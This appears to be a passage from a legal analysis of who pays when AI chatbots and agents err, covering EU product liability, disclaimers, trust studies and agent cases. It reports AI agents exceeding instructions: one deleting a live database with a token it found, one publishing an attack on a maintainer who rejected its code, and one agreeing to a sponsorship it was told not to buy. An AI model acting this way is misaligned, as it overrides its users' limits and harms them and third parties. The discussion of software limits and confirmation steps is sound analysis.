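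Winters will need medical evidence about causation. According to FindLaw, one of his doctors allegedly blamed the embolism on immobility from resting in the recliner. If that is right, the advice caused the illness. If he already had the clots, the advice only delayed treatment, and Winters would have to show that earlier treatment would have reduced the harm.

### The new European rules

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's product liability rules of 1985. It expressly counts software as a product, and its introductory recitals mention AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. A chatbot can be a product even if it is free to use, but the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

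*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives a reason for strict liability. It argues that the maker of a therapy chatbot would probably not be negligent if the chatbot departed radically from its purpose and advised a patient to harm themselves. This seems too generous to the maker, since anyone who offers therapy can expect to hear from suicidal patients. Still, a patient may be unable to find out what the maker did wrong.

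A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, who will use it and whether it can keep learning after release. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier.

Suppose a patient in 2027 follows a health chatbot's advice and is hospitalized. If she supports a plausible claim with evidence such as a transcript and a medical report, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable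 use. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The company may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This will seldom help with hallucinations, because developers have known about them for years, and the defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody could fix.

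Companies have a better argument in the recitals, which exclude information from the definition of a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The EU Court of Justice held under the old directive that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will argue that its false answers are information too. The patient can reply that the newspaper was only printed paper with a fixed text, while the chatbot is software designed to work out an answer to her question. Her argument seems stronger if the company offers the chatbot for health advice, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided the point.

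Every member state must also have national legislation implementing the directive in place by December 9, 2026. The German government approved its bill in December 2025. If a state is late, an injured person cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company and has to use existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The old rules continue to apply to products that companies placed on the market before the changeover. It may be hard to determine when a chatbot was placed on the market if its developer keeps updating it, because a substantial modification can count as a new product.

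### Why a lost fare or a damaged reputation does not count

Jake Moffatt could not have used product liability rules even if Air Canada's chatbot was defective, because Moffatt lost only money. American product liability law generally excludes pure economic loss, leaving it to contract law and to torts with narrower duties, such as negligent misrepresentation. The European directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data. Under its recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability.

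The usual justification for the rule is that financial losses can spread much further than injuries. If an airline's chatbot gave the same wrong refund rule to 10,000 passengers and each lost $600, the total would be $6 million, and the software's supplier might have no contract with any of them. The rule is harder to justify for the airline, which knows who bought its tickets. But the passengers can still sue the airline under the theories that Moffatt and other customers have used.

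The European Commission had proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to help people bring fault-based claims. *Manipulation and the AI Act* explains that courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output in some cases. This might have helped people recover financial losses that national law already covers, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

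Damage to reputation is not on the European list either, and only human beings can claim under the directive, so the Munich publishers could not have used it against Google. A person who developed a medically recognised illness because of a false accusation might try to claim, but would have to show that the defect caused the illness. A patient of the Hamm clinic would have a physical injury to claim for if a treatment harmed her after the chatbot had misstated the doctor's qualifications, but suing over the treatment would be much simpler.

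### Proposals to treat a false accusation as a defect

Some scholars would nevertheless apply product liability to defamation. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) discusses such a proposal by the law professor Nina Brown. A court would then ask whether the company could have built a safer chatbot, rather than what anyone at the company knew about the accusation.

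*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) stays within defamation law and would hold a developer liable if a defective design caused its chatbot to publish a false accusation. The paper cites Eugene Volokh, who points out that defamation claims have long covered mistakes in the design or operation of machines, even though nobody meant to make the statement.

The strongest objection to a separate product claim comes from the First Amendment. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that Jerry Falwell could not avoid the actual malice requirement by suing a magazine for emotional distress instead of defamation. It would probably apply the same rule to a public figure who sued over a chatbot's false accusation as a product defect. Evidence of a safer design could still help a private person prove negligence in a defamation claim.

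Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests a different limit, based on how the person was using the system. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings would apply when someone uses AI as a simple tool, and strict product liability would apply when a system drifts away from anything the user asked for, as in a scenario based on *Garcia*. But when a person follows an AI system's advice, Yao looks to negligent misrepresentation and professional malpractice. Winters would then be suing over bad advice, so he would have to prove carelessness. He could still use much of the same evidence, such as proof that OpenAI could easily have made ChatGPT tell people with his symptoms to see a doctor.

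## Whether warnings and terms of use protect the company

Most chatbots now carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes", and many companies' terms of use tell customers to verify the answers. Such a warning could help a company by changing what a reasonable reader takes the answer to mean, making it unreasonable to rely on the answer, showing that the company took care, or excluding liability by contract. Each effect helps against different claims, so a warning that helps a company win a defamation case may be useless in a dispute over a refund.

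### What a warning can do

A warning can make a reader treat an apparent statement of fact as a guess. This matters most in defamation and under the rules on misleading practices, because both depend on how people understand the text. It can also matter in contract, as when a chatbot says that a manager must confirm the price. A warning can count against a claimant who never saw it. Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because his friend Riehl had seen OpenAI's warning. But a warning helps the company only while it stays with the text. If Riehl had e-mailed ChatGPT's accusation against Walters to a colleague without the warning below the text box, the colleague would have read it as an ordinary statement of fact.

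A warning can also make it unreasonable to rely on an answer, which matters mainly in claims of negligent misrepresentation. Two English cases about human advisers had different outcomes. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The agency's claim failed because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor's report on a modest house carried a similar disclaimer, but the buyer won after a chimney collapsed. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable, partly because surveyors knew that such buyers relied on these reports instead of paying for a second one. An airline's help desk looks more like the surveyor than the bank, since the airline expects customers to buy tickets based on its answers.

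When a claimant must prove carelessness, the company can present its warning as a precaution. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI in the Walters case, says it showed that OpenAI "goes to great effort to warn users" about the hallucinations it cannot prevent. But a warning also proves that the company expected errors. If an airline warns that its chatbot may misstate refund rules, it can hardly argue later that such an error was unforeseeable. The claimant would then ask why the airline had not tested the chatbot's answers about refunds.

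### Limits on excluding liability

A company can go further and write into its terms that it is not liable for anything its chatbot says. Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a standard term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include one that limits a seller's duty to honour commitments made by its agents. A chatbot is not a legal agent, but it would be odd if a company could escape its commitments by replacing its sales staff with software. Under German law, standard terms also cannot exclude liability for gross negligence or for negligently injuring someone.

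Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has similar rules, which cover notices as well as contract terms. Section 50 may help customers even more. If a business tells a consumer something about itself or its service, and the consumer takes this into account when deciding to buy, the statement becomes part of the contract. The business cannot exclude its liability for the statement, but the statement is read together with any qualification the business gave on the same occasion.

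Suppose a London gym's chatbot tells a customer that members can cancel after one month, and he joins for that reason. A clause in the gym's terms saying that the chatbot's answers are not binding would probably not help the gym. But if the chatbot had said that only off-peak members can cancel after one month, a customer with a full membership could not ignore that condition.

Business customers have less protection than consumers, but English judges do not enforce every clause against them. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), a landlord told a prospective tenant that it knew of no environmental problems, then learned about asbestos and did not correct its answer. The lease stated that the tenant had not relied on anything the landlord said. The Court of Appeal held that this clause was unreasonable because it would have made the questions tenants usually ask before signing a lease pointless.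 A company that invites business customers to question its chatbot before they buy could face the same objection.

In the United States, a company first has to show that the customer agreed to its terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court held that users of two websites had not agreed to the terms by clicking a large green button, because the notice nearby was in tiny grey print and not reasonably conspicuous. Even accepted terms may not cancel a specific statement. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states apply to sales of goods, a general disclaimer normally cannot cancel a description that became part of the bargain. If a shop's chatbot says that a watch is waterproof, a clause disclaiming all warranties may not protect the shop. However, a written contract meant to be complete can exclude earlier statements.

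The FTC takes a similar approach to misleading claims. Under its guidance, a company can use a clear and conspicuous disclosure to qualify a claim, but not to contradict it. An airline can say that refunds are available and add, just as visibly, that some fares are excluded, but it cannot promise refunds after travel and then withdraw the promise on another page. A general notice that AI makes mistakes neither qualifies nor contradicts a claim, because it does not identify what is wrong with the answer.

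These clauses cannot bind anyone who never accepted them. The Munich publishers had no agreement with Google about AI Overviews, and a consumer association that sues over a misleading practice is not a party to the company's terms. A company could try to recover its losses from the user who typed the question, but that would not reduce what it owes the person the chatbot described.

### Why warnings helped in some cases and not in others

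| Case | Type of system | Warning | What the court made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | General assistant | In the terms, at login and below the text box | One of the main reasons why a reader like Riehl would not take the text as fact |
| Hangzhou | General assistant | On the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat | Evidence that the company took care |
| Munich | AI Overview | AI label, with more information behind a menu | Did not excuse the false statements |
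| Hamm | Clinic's own chatbot | None mentioned | Rejected the argument that patients know AI makes mistakes |
| British Columbia | Airline's own chatbot | None mentioned | Customer did not have to check another page |

The type of system probably explains most of the difference. A clinic or airline chatbot exists to tell customers about that one business, so a warning not to rely on its answers conflicts with the company's reason for offering it. The provider of a general assistant can more reasonably ask users to check its answers.

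The warnings also differed in wording and placement. OpenAI's notice mentioned errors about people, a fairly good description of the error about Walters, and the output itself contained further warnings, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. According to LG München I, Google's overviews carried a label identifying them as AI, but users had to click on three dots to open a box with further information about the source. The label did not warn readers that the text might be wrong.

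The users in the two cases companies won were also unusually sceptical. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, as Eric Goldman's blog notes, and Liang caught the Hangzhou chatbot's error during the conversation. No court is known to have ruled for a company because of a warning when the user had believed the false answer and lost money. The Georgia and Hangzhou rulings therefore give little support to a company facing a customer like Jake Moffatt.

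The cases that companies lost are not good evidence about warnings either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a research review, cites the Air Canada case as a sign that disclosure gives limited protection from liability. But the tribunal did not mention any warning, so the case shows only that a correct page elsewhere on the website was not enough to protect the airline.

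AEI sees the Georgia ruling as an incentive for AI companies to be open about their products' flaws. That is a benefit, but if courts give warnings too much weight, a company may find it cheaper to write one than to reduce the errors.

### What experiments show about trust and warnings

The Hamm court assumed, without citing evidence, that many consumers trust machines more than people. Google assumed, also without citing evidence, that users know not to trust AI blindly.

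The largest relevant experiment gives some support to both Google and the Hamm court. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as vaccines and gun control, to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They told some participants that AI had written the text and others that it was an ordinary search result. On average, participants trusted the same information less when they thought it came from AI. This favours Google, although the experiment compared AI with ordinary search results, whereas the Hamm court compared machines with people.

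Other results from the same experiment are worse for Google. Links to sources increased trust in the AI text, and broken or invented links increased it just as much. People who trusted the AI more also spent less time evaluating its results. The links that Google relied on in Munich therefore seem to discourage many readers from checking. Frequent users of AI also trusted it more than other people did, so customers will not necessarily become more careful as they gain experience with chatbots.

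Researchers can measure the effect of a warning more easily when they know which answers are wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 Americans difficult logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. For about a quarter of participants, every piece of advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". When the advice was wrong and differed from their first answer, participants rejected it 56% of the time with the disclaimer and 44% without it, a difference on the borderline of statistical significance.

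The disclaimer is worth having because it raised the rejection rate by 12 percentage points, but participants who saw it still followed the wrong advice in 44% of cases. It had little effect in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. The experiment may also overstate how much a warning helps real customers. Participants had already worked out their own answer, which few people do before asking about a refund. They also saw the disclaimer only a few times, and the researchers caution that people who see the same warning constantly may learn to ignore it.

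Other studies have had mixed results. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a warning helped 419 participants detect hallucinations without making them significantly more doubtful of true answers. However, the study asked participants to rate accuracy, which a customer booking a flight is not thinking about. In a 2026 trial summarised in a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the standard line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, while telling users where a system tends to fail looks more promising. It also notes that studies of companies' own chatbots are rare.

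The Hamm court and Google may both be partly right, because people can distrust AI in general and still believe a particular answer. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a message designed to lower trust in AI-generated information. According to the review, the message lowered general trust but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Checking can also go wrong. In the experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of those who trusted the chatbot most checked its answers with the chatbot itself.

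Despite these findings, a judge may still decide that customers should have checked the advice, even if most people would not. But if many attentive people follow wrong advice even with a short general warning, the warning is a poor reason to call a customer careless.

### A weak and a stronger notice for a refund chatbot

A weak notice would be a line of small grey type below the chat window: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." It does not mention refunds or say where to find the correct rule. Customers see the same line under answers about baggage or seat numbers, so it gives them no particular reason to doubt an answer about refunds.

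A stronger notice would appear inside every answer about refunds, in the same type size, before the customer pays: "This chatbot cannot approve refunds. Before you buy, read the refund rule for your fare here, or ask an employee to confirm it in writing." The word "here" would link directly to the rule. This notice identifies the risky subject and makes checking easy, both of which the research supports. The customer also learns that the chatbot has no authority to promise a refund, so a contract claim would be harder to win. The airline would have to pay employees to answer the extra questions, which would reduce the savings from the chatbot.

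The stronger notice would not help the airline if the linked page were out of date or the employee gave the same wrong answer. It might not help either if the chatbot then told the customer there was no need to check, since a customer could reasonably take that more specific statement as the airline's final word. Neither notice could take away the rights of a third person whom the chatbot had falsely accused, or stop a consumer association from seeking an order against a plainly false answer. Neither notice would excuse an airline that knew its chatbot was giving the wrong refund rule and left it online.

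## What the rulings mean for AI agents that act

AI agents take actions such as booking, buying, refunding and negotiating as well as producing text, and most run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. No court is known to have decided a customer's claim over a booking or payment that a company's AI agent got wrong, so lawyers have to reason from the chatbot rulings. A notice under a chatbot's answer about refunds can help only if the customer reads it before buying, but an agent that cancels a ticket by itself gives the customer no time to read a notice first.

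### From a false answer to a wrong act

A chatbot that misstates a refund rule does no harm until somebody acts on the answer. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* points out that an AI agent can log in to another system and cause the loss directly. The paper's main example is a coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database and its backups at PocketOS in 2026. The agent had instructions not to touch the live system, but it found an access token with broad permissions, and no technical barrier stopped it from using the token.

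The rules on attribution carry over to such acts. The Hamm court attributed the chatbot's answers to the clinic because the clinic had put the chatbot on its website in a particular configuration and could influence what it did. This reasoning applies at least as well to acts, because an AI agent can cancel a booking only if somebody has given it access to the booking system. The decision to give it access is easier to identify than any decision behind a false doctor's title, which a chatbot can produce without anyone's approval.

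The rules on reliance mostly do not apply when an AI agent acts instead of answering a question. If an airline's AI agent cancels a passenger's booking by mistake, she has not relied on a statement, so the airline cannot argue that she should have checked it, and a warning that AI makes mistakes is no defence. But she cannot sue for negligent misrepresentation, because nobody made a statement to her. She needs another claim, usually breach of the contract to carry her. Someone without a contract is in a weaker position if the loss is only financial.

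Reliance still matters when an AI agent negotiates, but there may be no human on the other side to read what it writes. Suppose an airline's AI agent tells a customer's AI agent that a fare is refundable, and the customer's agent buys the ticket without the customer ever seeing the statement. A judge who regards the agent as the customer's tool could find that the customer relied on the statement through it, since her loss is the same as if she had read it herself. But a program can compare an answer with the airline's published fare rules in seconds, so the argument that users should check what a chatbot tells them may be stronger against a customer who uses an AI agent than it was against Jake Moffatt.

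### Tool, employee or risky activity

The three main accounts of why an operator should be responsible for its AI agent differ most when the agent does something it was not supposed to do. Suppose an airline tells its AI agent to cancel bookings only when a customer asks, and the agent cancels one without a request.

If the AI agent is a tool, the airline is liable for the cancellation as the tool's user, which is the Restatement's position. The airline's instruction makes no difference, just as a factory owner cannot escape liability because a machine ignored its settings. This account is simple and fits the existing cases, but a claimant who sues in negligence must still show that the airline was careless.

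If the law treats the AI agent like an employee, the airline is usually liable as well. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if they disobey instructions, and handling cancellations is this agent's work. The exception for a "frolic", when an employee acts for purely personal purposes, would hardly help the airline, since software has no such purposes.

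Yao would nevertheless apply the concept of a frolic to software, using the system's log to identify one. If the log shows that the system replaced the user's goal with a different one, only the developer would be liable, under strict product liability. That could work for a physical injury, but a passenger with a purely financial loss would lose one defendant and have no strict liability claim against the developer.

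Yao compares a system that pursued the user's goal by means it chose itself to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a builder is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods, because the builder decides how to do the work. The comparison is reasonable for a private person who asks an AI agent to arrange a trip. But if it applied to companies such as airlines, they could escape liability by giving their AI agents a goal and no detailed instructions. Yao avoids this by including the company that deploys the system among those who may have to pay if the system lacked proper limits.

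An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising someone. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* applies both rules to AI agents. It suggests that negligent supervision fits better once an AI agent chooses other AI agents for parts of the job. Supervision would also be the main issue in a February 2026 incident that Yao describes. A volunteer maintaining a software project rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The person running the agent had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and had not read the post beforehand.

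Under the third account, running an AI agent is a risky activity, and whoever runs it should bear the harm. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and would judge the people who use them by objective standards instead of looking for intent. A stricter version, strict liability, would make the operator pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this an open legal question and warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using AI agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Existing law imposes strict liability for activities like blasting with explosives, mainly where they cause physical harm, so a court is unlikely to extend it to airline bookings without new legislation.

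Ordinary negligence law may lead to nearly the same result. Blycha and colleagues point out that, in published incidents, AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. An airline could therefore hardly argue that an unrequested cancellation by its agent was unforeseeable, but it could still show that it had taken sensible precautions.

### Schneier and Sanders on human and AI agents

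The best-known popular argument for comparing AI agents to employees is *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), published in the Guardian on June 24. Starting from the Munich ruling against Google, Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. They reason that a company would be liable for the inaccuracies of human writers it hired and bound by a contract its human agent signed. If AI excused companies from the same duties, they argue, companies would have a reason to replace people with software.

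The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the comparison with human agents is slightly overstated. A human agent can bind a company only when acting with actual or apparent authority. Under the same rule, a company would have a defence if its AI agent acted without that authority.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that liability might make some uses of AI agents unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and say this would be good. Their view is easier to accept for AI doctors than for an AI agent that saves customers an hour on the phone and occasionally gets a C$50 fee wrong. A company can compensate customers for such small errors and keep the system.

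No published reply to the essay is known, but readers raised objections in comments on the version on Schneier's blog, *AI and Liability* (2026). One predicted that AI suppliers would sell only to customers who accepted responsibility for whatever the system did, so the user would always pay. This is plausible between two businesses, but a supplier's contract with an airline cannot take away a passenger's rights. Another reader noted that the German ruling has no force outside Germany. A third worried that heavy legal duties favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, over individuals who use AI to do work that once required a staff.

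In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) offer a more serious alternative, although they were not answering the essay. They argue that courts should not apply agency law directly to AI agents, because software does not respond to incentives and penalties as people do. Instead, they would use agency law to identify harms, such as exceeding authority or favouring someone else's interests over the user's, and have engineers design systems to prevent them. For example, an airline's booking system could refuse any cancellation request from an AI agent that lacks the customer's confirmation, whatever led the agent to send it.

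This is good advice for preventing harm, and often better than relying on a lawsuit afterwards, but it does not help a court decide who should pay when the design fails. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman whose company used AI for customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them without a court ruling and kept testing the software for further errors.

### The Davos sponsorship

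One night in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent called Tasklet to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, the agent found people connected with the event, messaged them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about US$31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

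Heyneman told the organisers that he could not pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Nobody is known to have sued, so no court decided whether he owed the 24,000 francs.

The organisers would have had a reasonable claim. They saw only messages sent on Heyneman's behalf that accepted a price, not what he had typed the night before. If the agent is treated as a tool, he had used it to send those messages. If it is treated like an employee, it had no actual authority to buy a sponsorship, but Heyneman had let it negotiate for him, and a sponsorship is a normal thing to buy at such an event. He would have had a better defence if the organisers had known they were dealing with software, or if sponsors usually sign a written contract first. Swiss law, which might have applied, lets a person escape a contract over certain fundamental errors but can make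 them compensate the other side if their own carelessness caused the error.

Yao thinks a general request to arrange a speaking slot should not authorise a five-figure commitment. On this view, the company behind the agent may be liable if it let the software agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. That is fair between Heyneman and Shortwave, which built Tasklet, but much less fair to organisers who could not have known the cap was missing. It would be better for the user to be liable to the organisers and then recover from the developer if the design was at fault, although the developer's terms may limit what he can recover.

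Much would also depend on what Heyneman had told the agent. His case against the developer would be strong if he had forbidden any spending and the software had violated that instruction, but weak if he had written "do whatever it takes".

### A company's AI agent and a customer's own

Each side is normally responsible for the errors of the AI agent it has chosen to use. If an airline's AI agent charges a passenger twice, the airline has to return the money, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority would hold the airline responsible just as if an employee had made the mistake. If a passenger's own AI agent books the wrong date, the airline can usually keep the fare because it has received an ordinary order.

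Suppose a customer asks her AI agent for one pair of running shoes at C$120, and it orders three. People do buy three pairs, so the shop has no reason to suspect an error and can hold her to the price of C$360. If the agent had ordered 300 pairs, the shop should have realised something was wrong and could not insist on the sale. She may also have a right to return the shoes. Consumers in the European Union can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

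The customer may then try to hold the company that offers the AI agent responsible. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which has announced a partnership with OpenAI on AI agents that shop, will take responsibility for a purchase the cardholder does not want. Existing card protections may not cover such a purchase. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use, but the bank can argue that the customer authorized the AI agent by connecting her card to it. According to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026), a 40-member industry body governs the standard that AI agents use to spend money, while the US government has issued no rules of its own.

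If the shop and the customer both use AI agents, each is still responsible for what its own agent does. It is harder to decide whether one side knew about the other's mistake, as the court had to in *Quoine*, because there may have been no human on either side who was aware of it.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The most important American ruling on AI agents so far concerns an agent that shopped on Amazon for customers against Amazon's wishes. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to proceed. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal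 anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit set it aside on August 4. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

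In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the two sides used autonomy in the opposite way from the Hamm clinic. Amazon, the claimant, stressed that the Assistant acted autonomously, and argued that its acts were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it. Perplexity replied that the Assistant was mere software with no intent apart from what the user told it to do. Judge Milan Smith largely accepted Perplexity's view. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", he wrote, and the user was the person who had gained access to Amazon's computers.

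The product's design was crucial because only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. In 2016 the same court had held another company, Power Ventures, liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the earlier judges had assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers.

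The ruling is of little use to an airline whose own AI agent cancels a booking, because no outside user directed the cancellation. Even for a company like Perplexity, it does not decide who pays if the Assistant buys the wrong thing. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, but the court found this evidence of harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

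The judges also limited their ruling, writing that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Cooley adds that the court left open claims in contract and tort, and that an AI agent with more autonomy or a direct connection to the website might lead to a different result. A website can still enforce its terms of use. After LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the same anti-hacking statute, it won on its user agreement, and the case ended with a judgment for US$500,000.

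The dispute is still at an early stage, with no final judgment known by early December. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. The complaint alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon has also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its store.

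### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over harm to people who may never have been its customers. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable AI models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The complaint followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's AI agents and models, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No ruling was known by early December.

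If OpenAI was running the AI agents itself in tests, it cannot use Perplexity's argument that a customer gave the instructions. The victim of a cyberattack has no contract with the attacker and has not relied on anything the AI agent wrote. The case could show what precautions the law requires companies to take to protect strangers, which the chatbot rulings barely address. AB 316 bars defendants in some lawsuits from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but OpenAI could still dispute whether it should have foreseen the attacks.

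The allegation about public statements resembles the cases against companies that advertised their AI's accuracy. It concerns what people at OpenAI said about their safeguards, so the state could win on it without the court deciding who is responsible for an AI agent's acts.

### Fifty cancelled bookings and 1,000 waived fees

Suppose a Canadian airline's AI agent handles changes and cancellations. One morning it cancels 50 bookings without being asked. The airline refunds the fares, but each passenger has to pay C$600 more for a replacement ticket, a total of C$30,000. The same morning, the agent tells 1,000 customers that they can change their flights without the usual C$200 fee, although none of them qualifies. They all change their flights, and the airline forgoes C$200,000 in fees.

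The passengers with cancelled bookings can claim under ordinary contract law. The airline promised to carry them and did not, so it owes them C$30,000 unless a valid term limits its liability. Thorough testing of the agent would not change that. The 1,000 customers have no loss to claim, but the airline probably cannot collect the fee from them, because the agent offered a free change and they accepted it without any reason to suspect a mistake.

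| Theory | Cancelled bookings, C$30,000 | Waived fees, C$200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Airline pays | Airline bears the loss |
| AI agent as a tool | Airline pays in contract; in negligence only if it was careless | Airline bears the loss |
| AI agent as an employee | Airline pays, because cancellations are part of the job | Airline bears the loss if the agent appeared to have authority |
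| AI agent on a frolic | Passengers keep any contract claim, but have no strict product claim for lost money | Airline may try to deny the agent's authority |
| Risky activity | Airline pays even if it was careful | Airline bears the loss, since the activity harmed nobody else |
| Product liability | Passengers recover nothing from the supplier | Airline recovers nothing from the supplier |

In most rows the airline bears all C$230,000, at least at first. The choice of theory would matter more to someone who had no contract with the airline, such as a hotel that lost the passengers' business. The hotel could probably recover nothing in negligence because its loss is purely financial. Even the risky activity theory would help only if courts extended it to such losses.

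The airline may be able to recover some of the waived fees. If 100 of the customers had read online how to trick the agent and did so, they knew the airline had not really agreed to waive the fee. The airline could try to collect C$20,000 from them and would bear the other C$180,000. It would have to show what each customer had typed, and many airlines would not think C$200 per customer worth disputing.

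If the passengers' own AI agents had cancelled the bookings by mistake, the airline would have received 50 apparently valid requests. The passengers would then bear the C$30,000 loss instead of the airline, unless they could recover it from the companies behind their agents.

Suppose the airline's supplier has promised to indemnify it for up to C$100,000. If the clause covers every loss the agent causes, the airline recovers C$100,000 and bears the remaining C$130,000 itself. But many indemnities cover only claims by other people. The airline would then recover the C$30,000 it owes the passengers and nothing for the missing fees. Ordinary liability insurance also covers only claims by other people. With a deductible of C$10,000, it might pay C$20,000 towards the passengers' claims, but nothing for the missing fees.

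### What an operator can do beforehand

Baker Botts suggests that companies deploy an AI agent as carefully as they would hire an employee with signing authority. The comparison is useful because a company would not let a new employee waive C$200,000 in fees.

The simplest precaution is a limit in the software. If the airline's system refused to waive more than 20 fees a day without an employee's approval, the unapproved waivers could cost at most C$4,000 a day. The software has to enforce the limit whatever the AI agent generates. Instructing the agent to waive no more than 20 fees a day is much weaker, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* says that such an instruction does not count as a control if the system can still carry out the forbidden act.

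A confirmation step helps with acts that are harder to undo. Yao would require an AI agent to describe any irreversible, costly or legally significant act and get approval first. If the airline's agent had messaged each passenger and waited for a reply before cancelling a ticket, that would probably have prevented all 50 cancellations. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, similarly advises users in The Star to let the software draft any number of e-mails but check them before it sends any. Confirmation makes an agent less convenient, since Heyneman would have woken up to a list of questions. People who approve dozens of routine requests may also stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about acts above a certain price or risk.

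The company should also keep a log of what the AI agent received, what it did, which permissions it had and who approved each step. *Moffatt* shows how badly a company can do when it offers no evidence about its own system. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and cannot produce the records. The log may prove that the company was careless, but it may also show that the supplier's software ignored a valid limit, which the airline would need to prove to claim on the indemnity. The log should be hard to alter, or the other side will have reason to doubt it.

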